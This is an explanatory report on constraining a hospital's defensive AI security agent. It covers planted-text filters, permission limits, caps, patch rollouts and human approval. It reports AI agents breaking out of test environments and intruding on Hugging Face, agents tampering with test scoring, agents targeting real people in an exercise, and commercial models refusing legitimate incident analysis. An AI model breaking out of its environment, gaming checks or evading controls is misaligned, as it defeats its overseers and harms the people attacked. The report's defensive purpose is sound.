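The filters raised the detection rate from 25.0% to 94.5% at a 0.1% false positive rate, but they also raised the median delay from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, mainly because each request that passes needs three model calls in a row. Koutidis and colleagues also tried putting a smaller, faster model in front, which sent only suspicious requests to the full filter. The median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

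The test set was small, and the main results come from a single locally run model with 14 billion parameters. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries, but the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, it would block 60 of every 10,000 harmless entries instead of 10, and the agent would not analyse the blocked entries.

The researchers also simulated three attacks, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions. The system required manual approval for every action, and none of them ran.

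| Simulated attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Right action, right target |
| Remote control of a machine | 1 process to stop | Right action, but a target from the wrong field |
| Use of a valid account | 4 address blocks | Wrong action: the account stayed enabled |

In the second attack, the format check would have rejected the target. Koutidis and colleagues also count the third attack as contained, because blocking an address was a permitted action. But the intruder would still have had a working account and could have returned from another address.

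The agent can also choose a permitted action but apply it to the wrong target. A format check accepts any valid address, so it wouldn't stop the agent from blocking the address of the hospital's outside laboratory instead of an attacker's. Forty-one proposals from three scripted attacks are too few to show how often that would happen.

### Checks on every detail

A check on the target has to use information that the model did not supply. Before isolating a machine, the hospital's code could look it up in the inventory and confirm that the EDR system has an open alert for it. If false information in a log led the agent to conclude that a healthy server was infected, the code would refuse the request unless the server also had an alert. The code would also refuse some correct requests, for example when the agent spotted an intruder that the EDR system had missed.

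*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several other places to apply least privilege. Code can limit which tools the agent sees, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, and restrict how much data comes back and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. The paper says the field has no agreed way to evaluate such limits, and argues for measuring wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

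### Limits that change with the task

An agent investigating one laptop doesn't need permission to isolate 4,999 other computers. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes new limits for each task. Each rule names a tool and the values the agent may use with it, and the system blocks any request that no rule allows. For an alert about one ward laptop, the rules might let the agent read that laptop's records and isolate only that laptop.

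A language model writes the agent's first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program uses formal logic to compare the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case they need approval. Even if planted text deceived the model that writes the rules, the agent could not gain permissions without that approval.

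On two sets of prompt injection tests, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the first and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the second, while the agent did its ordinary tasks about as well as before. The researchers set the system to approve every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person instead reviewed the initial rules and every change that widened them on the first set, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes on that set needed approval. Most of Progent's failures on the second set involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

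The first set covered tasks such as banking, travel bookings and office messages, which differ from security work in two ways. Shi and colleagues derive the first rules from the user's request, so they assume it is trustworthy, but a defensive agent often starts from an alert that an attacker partly wrote. A larger share of rule changes would probably also need approval during a spreading attack, because each newly infected machine would require wider rules.

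*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depended on the rules being correct and complete, and because hostile text could loosen those rules during an update. The current version's approval step addresses the second problem, unless the approver accepts everything. Progent checks only the agent's use of tools, so it would not stop a misleading summary from reaching an analyst.

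### Checking a whole response plan

Sometimes each step in an incident response is reasonable but the order is wrong. For instance, restoring an infected machine before copying the evidence may destroy the only record of how the intruder got in. *SOCpilot* therefore checks the entire plan before an analyst sees it.

Barbieri and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 real incidents from one security centre in the financial sector. Each model proposed two plans per incident, one with the policy rules in the prompt and one without. The five possible actions were collecting evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outgoing address and restoring a machine. A fixed program then applied four rules to the plans. It could add a missing step, put evidence collection before a restoration, or remove an action that lacked approval.

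Putting the rules in the prompt reduced the share of plans that broke a rule from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study does not establish why. The checking program removed 466 unapproved actions across the 800 plans, 431 of which were restorations. It removed no step that the analysts had also taken.

The program removed those 466 actions because the records contained no approval, but an analyst might have approved some of them. Only the two approval rules were triggered, so the results don't show how well the program corrects the order of steps in real incidents.

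The program also could not fix a weak plan. Analysts had reset administrator passwords in 515 cases where the models' plans did not, and no rule required those resets. The rules also did not check which machine an action would affect, so if the hospital used only this kind of check, an approved plan could still isolate the wrong server.

### Systems the agent may never touch

The hospital can put some systems off limits to the agent regardless of the evidence. Obvious candidates include the 50 computers that control scanners and laboratory equipment, the patient-record servers, the domain controllers and the machines that store logs. Progent supports fixed rules of this kind, which take priority over the rules for any single task.

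OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For isolation, that would be the EDR system itself. If the EDR product can enforce a ban on the agent's account, the ban would also stop someone who stole the agent's token and bypassed the hospital's checking code.

An intruder on a protected machine will stay connected until a person acts, and at night that person is whoever is on call. The hospital may accept that delay for a scanner in use, but it should do so knowingly.

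Lists also go out of date. If the hospital lists the machines that the agent may not isolate, the agent can isolate a new scanner until someone adds it to the list. Listing the machines that the agent may isolate is safer for a hospital, because the agent then can't isolate a scanner that everyone forgot about, though a forgotten laptop has to wait for a person to isolate it.

An agent may also disrupt a protected system indirectly. It could leave the laboratory equipment connected but disable the account that sends in the equipment's results, or block the address the equipment reports to. The ban therefore has to cover those accounts and addresses too.

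### Caps on rate and number

Even good checks will sometimes approve the wrong request, and a cap on actions limits how often that can happen before someone notices. An agent that can isolate 200 computers a minute could isolate 3,000 in 15 minutes. With a cap of 10 an hour, it could isolate at most 10 in that time and 80 over an eight-hour night.

The cap should cover any 60-minute period, because if the count restarts on the hour, the agent could isolate 10 machines at 1:59 and 10 more at 2:00. It should also apply to all the hospital's agents combined and be enforced somewhere that a thief with the agent's token cannot bypass. Koutidis and colleagues limit both the number of actions in each processing cycle and how soon the system can repeat an action against the same target.

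A cap is much less useful for read access, because a single file may hold every patient's diagnosis. It also cannot replace the list of protected systems, because it counts all machines equally. Isolating ten patient-record servers could stop the hospital's work, whereas isolating ten laptops is a nuisance.

The cap also slows the agent's response when an attack really is spreading. Suppose malware has reached 40 office computers by the time the agent detects it. At 200 isolations a minute, the agent could cut them all off in 12 seconds. Capped at 10 an hour, it isolates 10 and leaves 30 connected. If each of those infects one more computer an hour, there are 60 an hour later. The agent isolates another 10, leaving 50, and after another hour there are 100. The number keeps growing each hour until someone raises the cap or stops the attack another way.

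The drawback of these limits is probably growing. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many recent US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to work faster and attack more targets. Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026) covers the resulting pressure on defenders to respond more quickly. But CISA also tells organisations to give every account only the minimum permissions it needs, so faster attacks don't justify removing the limits altogether.

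A cap should therefore alert someone when the agent reaches it, and that person should be able to raise it for a short time. The hospital could also set different caps for different actions, as in this example:

| Action | Conditions the code checks | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Office desktop with an open EDR alert | 10 an hour |
| Block an address | Outside address that belongs to no supplier, for 24 hours only | 20 an hour |
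| Disable an account | Ordinary staff account, not an administrator or a program | 5 an hour |
| Stop a process | Not a clinical program | 10 an hour |

These numbers are only illustrations. The hospital could start by checking its records for the most machines its staff had to isolate in any one hour during a real attack. A cap of 10 leaves some room if that number is 4, but if it is 60, the cap would have been too low when the hospital most needed to isolate machines.

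### Short-lived credentials

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. OpenAI recommends giving the agent a credential for one task, which the agent exchanges for narrower ones, each limited to a particular system and action. It also advises storing credentials outside the text that the model reads, so planted instructions cannot make the model reveal them.

Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and making any extra rights temporary. At the hospital, the agent could normally have read-only access, receive the right to isolate one machine when a task requires it, and lose that right when the task ends. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

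Temporary access makes the agent dependent on the service that issues its credentials. If an attack disables that service, the agent cannot respond to the attack. The hospital also needs to check that its agent works with temporary access, since not every agent does.

Token expiry alone still allows a lot of harm. Without a cap, a thief with a token that lasts 15 minutes and covers every machine could disconnect more than half the hospital's computers. An intruder who controls the software that runs the agent could also keep requesting new tokens.

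An agent can also keep a permission after the reason for granting it no longer applies. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical support agent whose system checks permissions only at startup. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent continues to rely on the earlier decision and can use functions that should require a new check each time. Checking permissions on every request avoids relying on an old decision but adds a little delay to each request.

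### No power over its own limits

All these limits depend on settings, and an agent that can change those settings can bypass the limits. It could edit the action list, raise the cap or remove a server from the protected list. ASD's ACSC recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges and keeping them in environments where they cannot write to the logs. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

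The same restriction should cover detection rules, even though adjusting them to reduce false alarms is useful work that an agent could do well. The agent could still draft changes for a hospital analyst to test and install. This would take longer, but it would stop the agent from silencing alerts about its own behaviour.

This arrangement can fail when one permission allows several actions. For example, Microsoft's permission to manage security settings also allows suppressing alerts. Microsoft recommends analysing all of an agent's permissions together. The hospital should also log in as the agent and try to change each setting.

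Even limits outside the model can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended overlapping layers of control, so that one failure does not expose everything. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions against their operator's controls. The practices begin with technical controls and include securing the monitoring systems. They are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but may also apply to those that use them.

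Official advice differs on how much a defensive agent should do. ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote in May 2026 that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out even an agent that searches the hospital's logs, since logs contain sensitive information. But two months later the Australian Signals Directorate, the parent body of ASD's ACSC, said it expected agents to make defenders much more effective. It advised starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy as confidence grows. A hospital following that advice could begin by giving the agent redacted logs and no power to act, and later let it isolate a few office desktops an hour.

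## Agents that find and patch vulnerabilities

Installing patches is the third job the hospital is considering for its agent, and the limits that suit the other two don't fit it well. A cap of ten an hour makes sense for isolating machines, but patching 5,000 computers at that rate would take three weeks. Patching also requires permission to install software, which lets the agent run new code on every machine it covers. Having the agent look for flaws as well adds another problem, because proving that a flaw is real takes much the same skill as exploiting it.

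An emergency in October 2026 involving PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, showed how close those two skills are. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024. Nobody could find a way to use it in an attack, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take over servers through the same flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The fix then became the Foundation's top priority.

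The proof that persuaded the developers would have been just as useful to an attacker. Pearlman (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that Calif, which had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accidentally published a video of its working attack the day before the fix came out.

### From scan to installation

A patch goes through six steps, and an agent could do any of them.

| Step | What the agent does | Permission needed | Harm it allows |
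|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Looks for known flaws on machines, or new ones in source code | Log in to every machine, or read the code | An outsider gets a list of weak points |
| Confirm | Shows that someone could trigger the flaw | Run code on a test system | A working attack leaks or reaches live systems |
| Fix | Writes a correction or chooses the vendor's update | Propose code changes or select updates | A new flaw or a hidden way in |
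| Review | Checks that the fix is correct | Approve changes | A bad fix goes through |
| Test | Runs the corrected program | Install software on test machines, often with copied data | Leaked patient data, or tests altered so that the fix passes |
| Install | Puts the fix on working machines | Administrator rights on all of them | Any code on 5,000 computers |

The hospital has no source code for most of its software, so the vendor confirms the flaw and writes the fix. The hospital's agent would scan for flaws, then test and install the patches. It could usually rely on the vendor's list of flaws instead of confirming each one itself. The hospital would then install some patches for flaws that nobody could exploit on its network, but it would not need an agent that builds attacks.

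If the hospital wants to confirm flaws, for example in a patient portal its own staff wrote, it should use a test system with no connection to the live network or the internet. In UK AISI's exercise, some agents with internet access targeted real people and organisations.

An agent that writes a fix should not be able to approve it or change the tests, since agents sometimes cheat by tampering with the scoring. The component that installs updates could accept only those with a valid vendor signature, much like a closed action list. The agent could still install updates at a bad time or on the wrong machines, but it could not install its own software.

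### What repair agents can do

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest public test of AI patching, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and fix flaws in real open-source software. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one repair system, says that teams could not intervene once the round had started. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it.

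The organisers of DARPA's AIxCC hid 70 artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. DARPA has also published higher rates of 86% and 68% for the same counts. These match a total of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, rather than 70.

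The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and the results depended heavily on the programming language. They patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, as CyberScoop also reported. Six is a small sample, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. But PHP is written in C, so these results are little help in judging whether an agent could have repaired the October flaws.

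DARPA's cost of about $152 per success covers any successful submission, including one that only demonstrates a flaw, so it is not the cost per patch.

Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, reports that its system was more than 90% accurate and submitted the largest patch of the contest, at over 300 lines. That was a good result in a contest, where a wrong patch loses points, but a hospital that installed every patch automatically would also install the wrong ones on machines in use. *SoK* (2026), a study of the whole competition, found a persistent gap between what the techniques could do and how reliable the systems were.

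The contestants also had materials that a hospital rarely has, even in part, for the software that runs its wards. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses the contest's Java flaws and lists what a repair system receives for each one: the full source code, a proof of the flaw that runs in a prepared environment, the program that feeds in test inputs, and scripts that check whether the software still works. With these, an agent can try a fix, check whether the proof still triggers the flaw, and try again if it does.

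There is clearer evidence that these systems can find flaws in ordinary software. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to use their systems on important open-source software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Someone still has to read the reports. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but the PHP Foundation says a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

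### Models with fewer refusals

AI companies train their models to refuse requests that look like hacking, but this also hinders defenders, as Hugging Face found in 2026. Some companies therefore give approved defenders access to models that refuse less often.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers work such as sorting vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research. Individual adults, businesses and governments can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to approved organisations. OpenAI may ask applicants who they are, what defensive work they plan and which account they will use, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

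In late November 2026, Blue approval reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the customer had Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, needed a separate approval. The reduced refusals are off by default until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not share their access with outsiders.

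OpenAI's help page covers who may use the models in more detail than how OpenAI monitors them. GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Approval for Daybreak does not include "zero data retention", in which a provider does not store a customer's requests. A hospital should therefore assume that OpenAI may keep its prompts, which could describe flaws the hospital has not yet patched. Even customers with zero data retention must set up a separate form of safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

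Companies disagree about how widely to share such models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its own programme at the time. The case against wide access is that vetting checks the applicant, but a thief or a disgruntled employee may later use the account. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that attackers may seek to exploit the same tools and that its checks will not prevent all misuse. The case against narrow access is that attackers will get capable models anyway, while small organisations like the hospital will still lack access.

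The work on PHP is good evidence for giving defenders some access. Calif audited the language as part of an OpenAI programme for open-source software, and the PHP Foundation had earlier arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Without such work, the 2024 flaw might have remained a low priority until an attacker found a way to exploit it.

The hospital probably doesn't need any of this. An agent that installs vendors' updates doesn't need to write attacks, so an ordinary model is enough. If the hospital hires a firm to test its portal, the firm can apply for its own access and keep that access separate from the agent that has administrator rights.

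### When attackers control the updates

In 2020, intruders hid code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software, and customers installed it along with the legitimate changes. In a securities filing that December, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

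The updates carried SolarWinds' own valid signature, so a rule that accepts only signed updates would have let them in. Installing them slowly would not have helped much either, because the first affected versions came out in March, the software seemed to work normally, and nobody raised the alarm until December. A customer could have limited the damage by restricting what the Orion server could reach, both inside the network and on the internet. The hospital's agent should have the same limits, since its vendor will update it too.

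Managed service providers use Kaseya's software to maintain their clients' computers and install programs on them. In July 2021, criminals broke into servers running the software and used them to distribute ransomware. Kaseya said that fewer than 60 of its direct customers were affected, but many of these were providers with their own clients, and the total came to as many as 1,500 businesses.

The Kaseya attackers took over a system meant for installing software and used it to install their own, without tampering with Kaseya's updates. At the hospital, an intruder who controlled the patch system would ignore any schedule that only the agent was following. The patch system should therefore enforce the schedule, and changing the schedule should require a different account from the agent's.

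### An outage with no attacker

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers, and the machines that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The update crashed an average of roughly 109,000 machines for every minute it was available. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet installed it, but many of the others could not start properly and needed manual repair.

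As a precaution, many customers had used CrowdStrike's settings to keep some machines a version or two behind the latest sensor software, so that others would meet any problems first. But the faulty file was an update to the sensor's detection content, which those settings did not cover, and it went to everyone. According to CrowdStrike's review, a bug in its checking program let the file through. The company has since introduced staged releases for such content and given customers more control over when they receive it.

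The hospital should ask each vendor which updates bypass the hospital's rollout schedule, including updates to the defensive agent. Rolling out monthly patches carefully does not protect it from a detection file that reaches all 5,000 machines at once.

### A staged rollout for the hospital

An agent could install each patch on 50 computers, then on 500, then on the rest. After each of the first two groups, it would have to wait while separate code checks that the machines still work.

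| Stage | Computers | Total patched | Pause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 500 | 550 | 24 hours |
| 3 | 4,450 | 5,000 | None |

If a patch crashes every machine that installs it, the hospital loses 50 computers instead of 5,000. If the problem appears only during the second pause, it loses 550.

The check should confirm that each machine has restarted, can reach the patient-record system and can print. A crashed computer cannot report the crash, so the check must treat a missing response as a failure. Otherwise, a patch like CrowdStrike's would crash 50 machines without registering a failure, and the rollout would continue. The agent should not judge the result itself, because it might explain away the missing responses.

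Rarer faults are harder to catch. If a patch breaks one computer in 100, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 40% in the first 50 computers, but more than 99% in the next 500. This assumes the computers are a fair sample. If the first 50 were all new desktops in the IT office, the check could miss a fault that affects every old laptop on the wards. The first group should include each common type of computer, spread across departments so that no ward loses all its computers at once. Computers that control scanners need a separate schedule agreed with their manufacturers.

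With these precautions, the last 4,450 computers get the patch 28 hours later than they could have, and an attacker can use the flaw on them until it arrives.

The delay is worthwhile if staging saves more computers from bad patches than attackers disable in the meantime. As a rough example, suppose one patch in 200 would crash every computer, and the first check would always catch it. Staging then saves 4,950 computers once every 200 patches, or about 25 per patch on average. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker uses the flaw to disable all 5,000 computers during those 28 hours, the delay leads to an average loss of 5 computers per patch, so staging is better. But if attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 in 50, the average loss is 100 computers per patch, and the hospital should move faster.

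These probabilities are made up, and the hospital won't know the real ones. The calculation also counts a crashed computer and one hit by ransomware as equal losses. Ransomware is usually harder to recover from, and the attacker may have copied patient data, so the hospital has reason to shorten the pauses somewhat sooner than it would based on the calculation alone.

A patch rollout can move faster and still keep its stages if the pauses between them are shorter. With pauses of 30 minutes and two hours, the last computers would wait two and a half hours instead of 28, which removes about 90% of the added exposure. The first check would still catch a patch that crashes machines immediately, but it would miss slower faults, such as a program that fails only when the night shift runs its reports.

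### The case for speed

The PHP emergency is a good recent test of how much a delay in patching matters. The fixes came out on October 21, 2026, a day after details of the flaws began to leak. Barnes (2026) reported in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that only updating gave complete protection. According to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, the first known attempts to exploit the flaws dated from October 17, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began shortly after the patches appeared.

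The damage was smaller than many people expected. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, found no initial wave of mass break-ins. He credits the secrecy that let the largest web hosts patch early and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and that the attacks led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. Some in the industry now wonder whether it overreacted, a question Irei (2026) takes up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The low number of known victims can't settle this, because it could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the rush to patch worked.

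In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) reports that a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server set up as bait. A hospital that kept to its normal 28-hour schedule would have left most of its machines open for longer than that.

PHP runs mainly on web servers, though, not on ward desktops. Suppose the hospital has four servers that use it, all running the patient portal. That is too few for groups of 50 and 500, so the agent could patch one server, wait half an hour for the check, and then patch the other three. It should also start with internet-facing machines, whereas in a normal month the hospital would probably leave its most important servers until last.

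The hospital can also switch the portal off while it tests the patch. An alert from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, advised organisations to consider this if they could not update immediately. According to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026), 32 British government services were offline on October 22, mostly as a precaution during updates. Patients would be unable to see their appointments online for an hour or two, but the wards would carry on as usual, and the hospital would not have to choose between installing an untested patch and leaving the flaw open. An agent allowed to disconnect those four servers, and nothing else, could do this at night while the team is asleep.

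Much of the delay in October came from operators working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and whether it had installed properly, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes. Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours, and he gives much of the credit to an up-to-date list of which servers ran which version. He was promoting the tool that kept the list, but the point is plausible. An agent can keep such a list with read-only access, so the hospital could gain much of that speed without giving the agent permission to install patches.

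A fast patch can also be too late, or incomplete. Because attempts began four days before the fix, a server patched within minutes of the fix's release might already have had an intruder on it, and installing the patch would not have removed them. Pearlman, relaying press reports, says the fix included about 200 files and more than 10,000 new lines of code, which leaves a lot of room for mistakes. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, PHP patched seven more critical flaws on November 19, one of which came from an incomplete fix in October.

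The hospital would therefore have faced two emergencies in a month. If AI keeps finding old flaws at this rate, an emergency exception that lets the agent skip the checks could soon apply to a large share of its patches. If the hospital wrote a second schedule in advance, with short pauses, it could patch quickly and still try the new code on a few machines first.

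## Deciding which actions need human approval

Someone at the hospital has to decide when to switch from the normal patch schedule to the fast one. For each of the agent's other actions, the hospital must decide in advance whether the agent can act alone or needs a person's approval. Requiring approval prevents some misuse and some mistakes. For example, an analyst who knows that the outside laboratory has just changed its address can stop the agent from blocking the new one. But an intruder can continue an attack while the agent waits for approval, and an analyst who gets hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

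### How long the hospital can wait

CrowdStrike reports that the average breakout time in criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, adds that this was 65% faster than the year before, and that one intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. All these figures are CrowdStrike's own.

Suppose the hospital's on-call person needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and judge a request. The agent would have to ask for approval within 14 minutes of the break-in to stop an average intruder from reaching a second machine. Approval would come too late against the intruder who started copying data after four minutes, even if the agent noticed the break-in at once. A 15-minute delay would make little difference against a group like Volt Typhoon, which aims to stay hidden for a long time.

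### Why reviewers approve too much

Hospitals have experience with software that interrupts people too often. Electronic prescribing systems warn doctors about doses and drug interactions, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Overriding them was often right, because many didn't matter for the patient. But people who dismiss warnings all day may also dismiss one that matters, a problem known as alert fatigue.

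People also tend to trust a computer's advice more than they should. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviews research on this, mostly from medicine. In the pooled studies of software that advises clinicians, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Neither review covers analysts who approve an agent's actions, so the percentages do not apply to them. But fatigue and misplaced trust would both lead reviewers to read less of each request, making them more likely to approve it.

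Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 400 actions a day, most of them small, such as closing an alert or collecting a suspicious file. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours. An analyst with four hours for reviews could spend 36 seconds on each request. If requests came evenly around the clock, the person on call at night would get one every 3.6 minutes. Reviewing only the 20 most serious actions would take 40 minutes a day.

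Ordinary code can choose those 20 by sorting the requests by type of action and target. The agent should not choose them, because planted text could lead it to treat a harmful action as routine and rank it near the bottom.

### Hugging Face's weekend in July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used AI to discover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company uses language models to sort its security telemetry, and the link between several signals revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards while testing their hacking ability.

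Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* says Hugging Face's AI had connected the signals, but the finding did not seem critical enough to wake the response team in time. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered the company's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut their access on Monday, July 13. They were inside for about two and a half days, so an alert from inside those systems could have waited no longer than that.

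One reason may be that the early signs were weak. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the agents' first probes fell below the threshold for escalation. An analyst who saw only one of them would have had little reason to call a colleague on a Saturday.

Human approval steps do slow defenders down in general, which is the criticism in a CyberScoop commentary on the incident. But the reported failure at Hugging Face came earlier, because the people who could have approved a response didn't get the alarm in time. An agent with permission to isolate machines might have ended the intrusion sooner, but only if it acted on weaker evidence than the company required to wake someone. It would then also have acted on more false alarms. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

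Some limits worked that weekend without human approval. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's access controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still accessed one record that held 136 keys. The company found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the software it distributes.

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Forlini (2026), citing Reuters in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, writes that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

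### AI in the investigation

AI's benefit to Hugging Face was clearer once the investigation began. The company had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 logged events to work out what the intruders had done, which credentials they had touched and which activity was a distraction. It says this took hours instead of days. SANS gives a more modest figure of about a day instead of three or four. Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* points out that the companies describing the incident have commercial reasons to make their models sound formidable, though Prophet Security is itself a vendor.

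Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused a large part of the work. The analysis required sending the models real attack material, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Because the company ran the model on its own machines, neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in it went to an outside provider.

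*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reprints parts of that account, reports about 17,600 recovered actions, too many to reconstruct by hand. Most had failed, which made the few that succeeded hard to find. The agents were also noisy. SANS notes that nobody had told them to avoid detection, and suggests that defenders rehearse for a stealthy attacker.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. This is easier for a company that hosts AI models than for a hospital. The hospital could instead ask the firm it would call in an emergency whether that firm has one ready. It should also test whether its own agent will analyse real attack records. If the agent refuses during an incident, the person on call will have to decide whether to approve a request without any analysis.

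### Approval by a second administrator

After the attack on Stryker, in which intruders reportedly wiped thousands of devices, CISA urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive or high-impact actions. Its examples include wiping devices and changing applications, scripts, administrative roles and configurations. The management system holds each request until another administrator approves it. An intruder with one stolen administrator account could still request 5,000 wipes at the hospital, but no computer would be wiped unless another administrator approved.

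This protection fails if the intruder has both accounts. If each account had a 1 in 20 chance of being compromised and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 400. But the risks are often linked. An intruder who takes over the domain controller may get both accounts at once, and an administrator who can reset a colleague's password may be able to approve their own request. CISA also recommends multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, which makes each account harder to steal. The hospital should make sure neither approver can reset the other's login.

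Requiring two accounts also doesn't guarantee that two people are involved. If the agent has its own administrator account, a technician could tell it to request a wipe and then approve the request from his own account. If the hospital lets the agent approve routine requests to save time, an intruder with one stolen account would only need to mislead the agent to get a request approved. The agent should therefore never act as an approver, and the system should record who started each task and refuse that person's approval. The hospital needs to check whether its management software can do this, because software that compares only account names would count the technician and the agent as two different administrators.

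A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see only the agent's summary. Planted text can distort a summary, and the agent may add accurate details that make a false diagnosis more convincing. The approval screen should show the exact action, its target, the original alert, and the machine's inventory entry. Without the inventory entry, a reviewer could approve a request to "isolate an infected workstation" and not know that the workstation runs the CT scanner. Checking the evidence may take more than two minutes, which is another reason to review fewer actions.

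An approval should cover one action on one target and expire soon. Otherwise, the agent could get approval to isolate a laptop and use that approval an hour later to isolate a server.

At night, the hospital has only one person on call, so nobody can give a second approval. Wiping a lost laptop can usually wait until morning if the disk is encrypted. For urgent actions, the hospital has to put a second person on call or accept one person's decision.

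### A rule for choosing what to review

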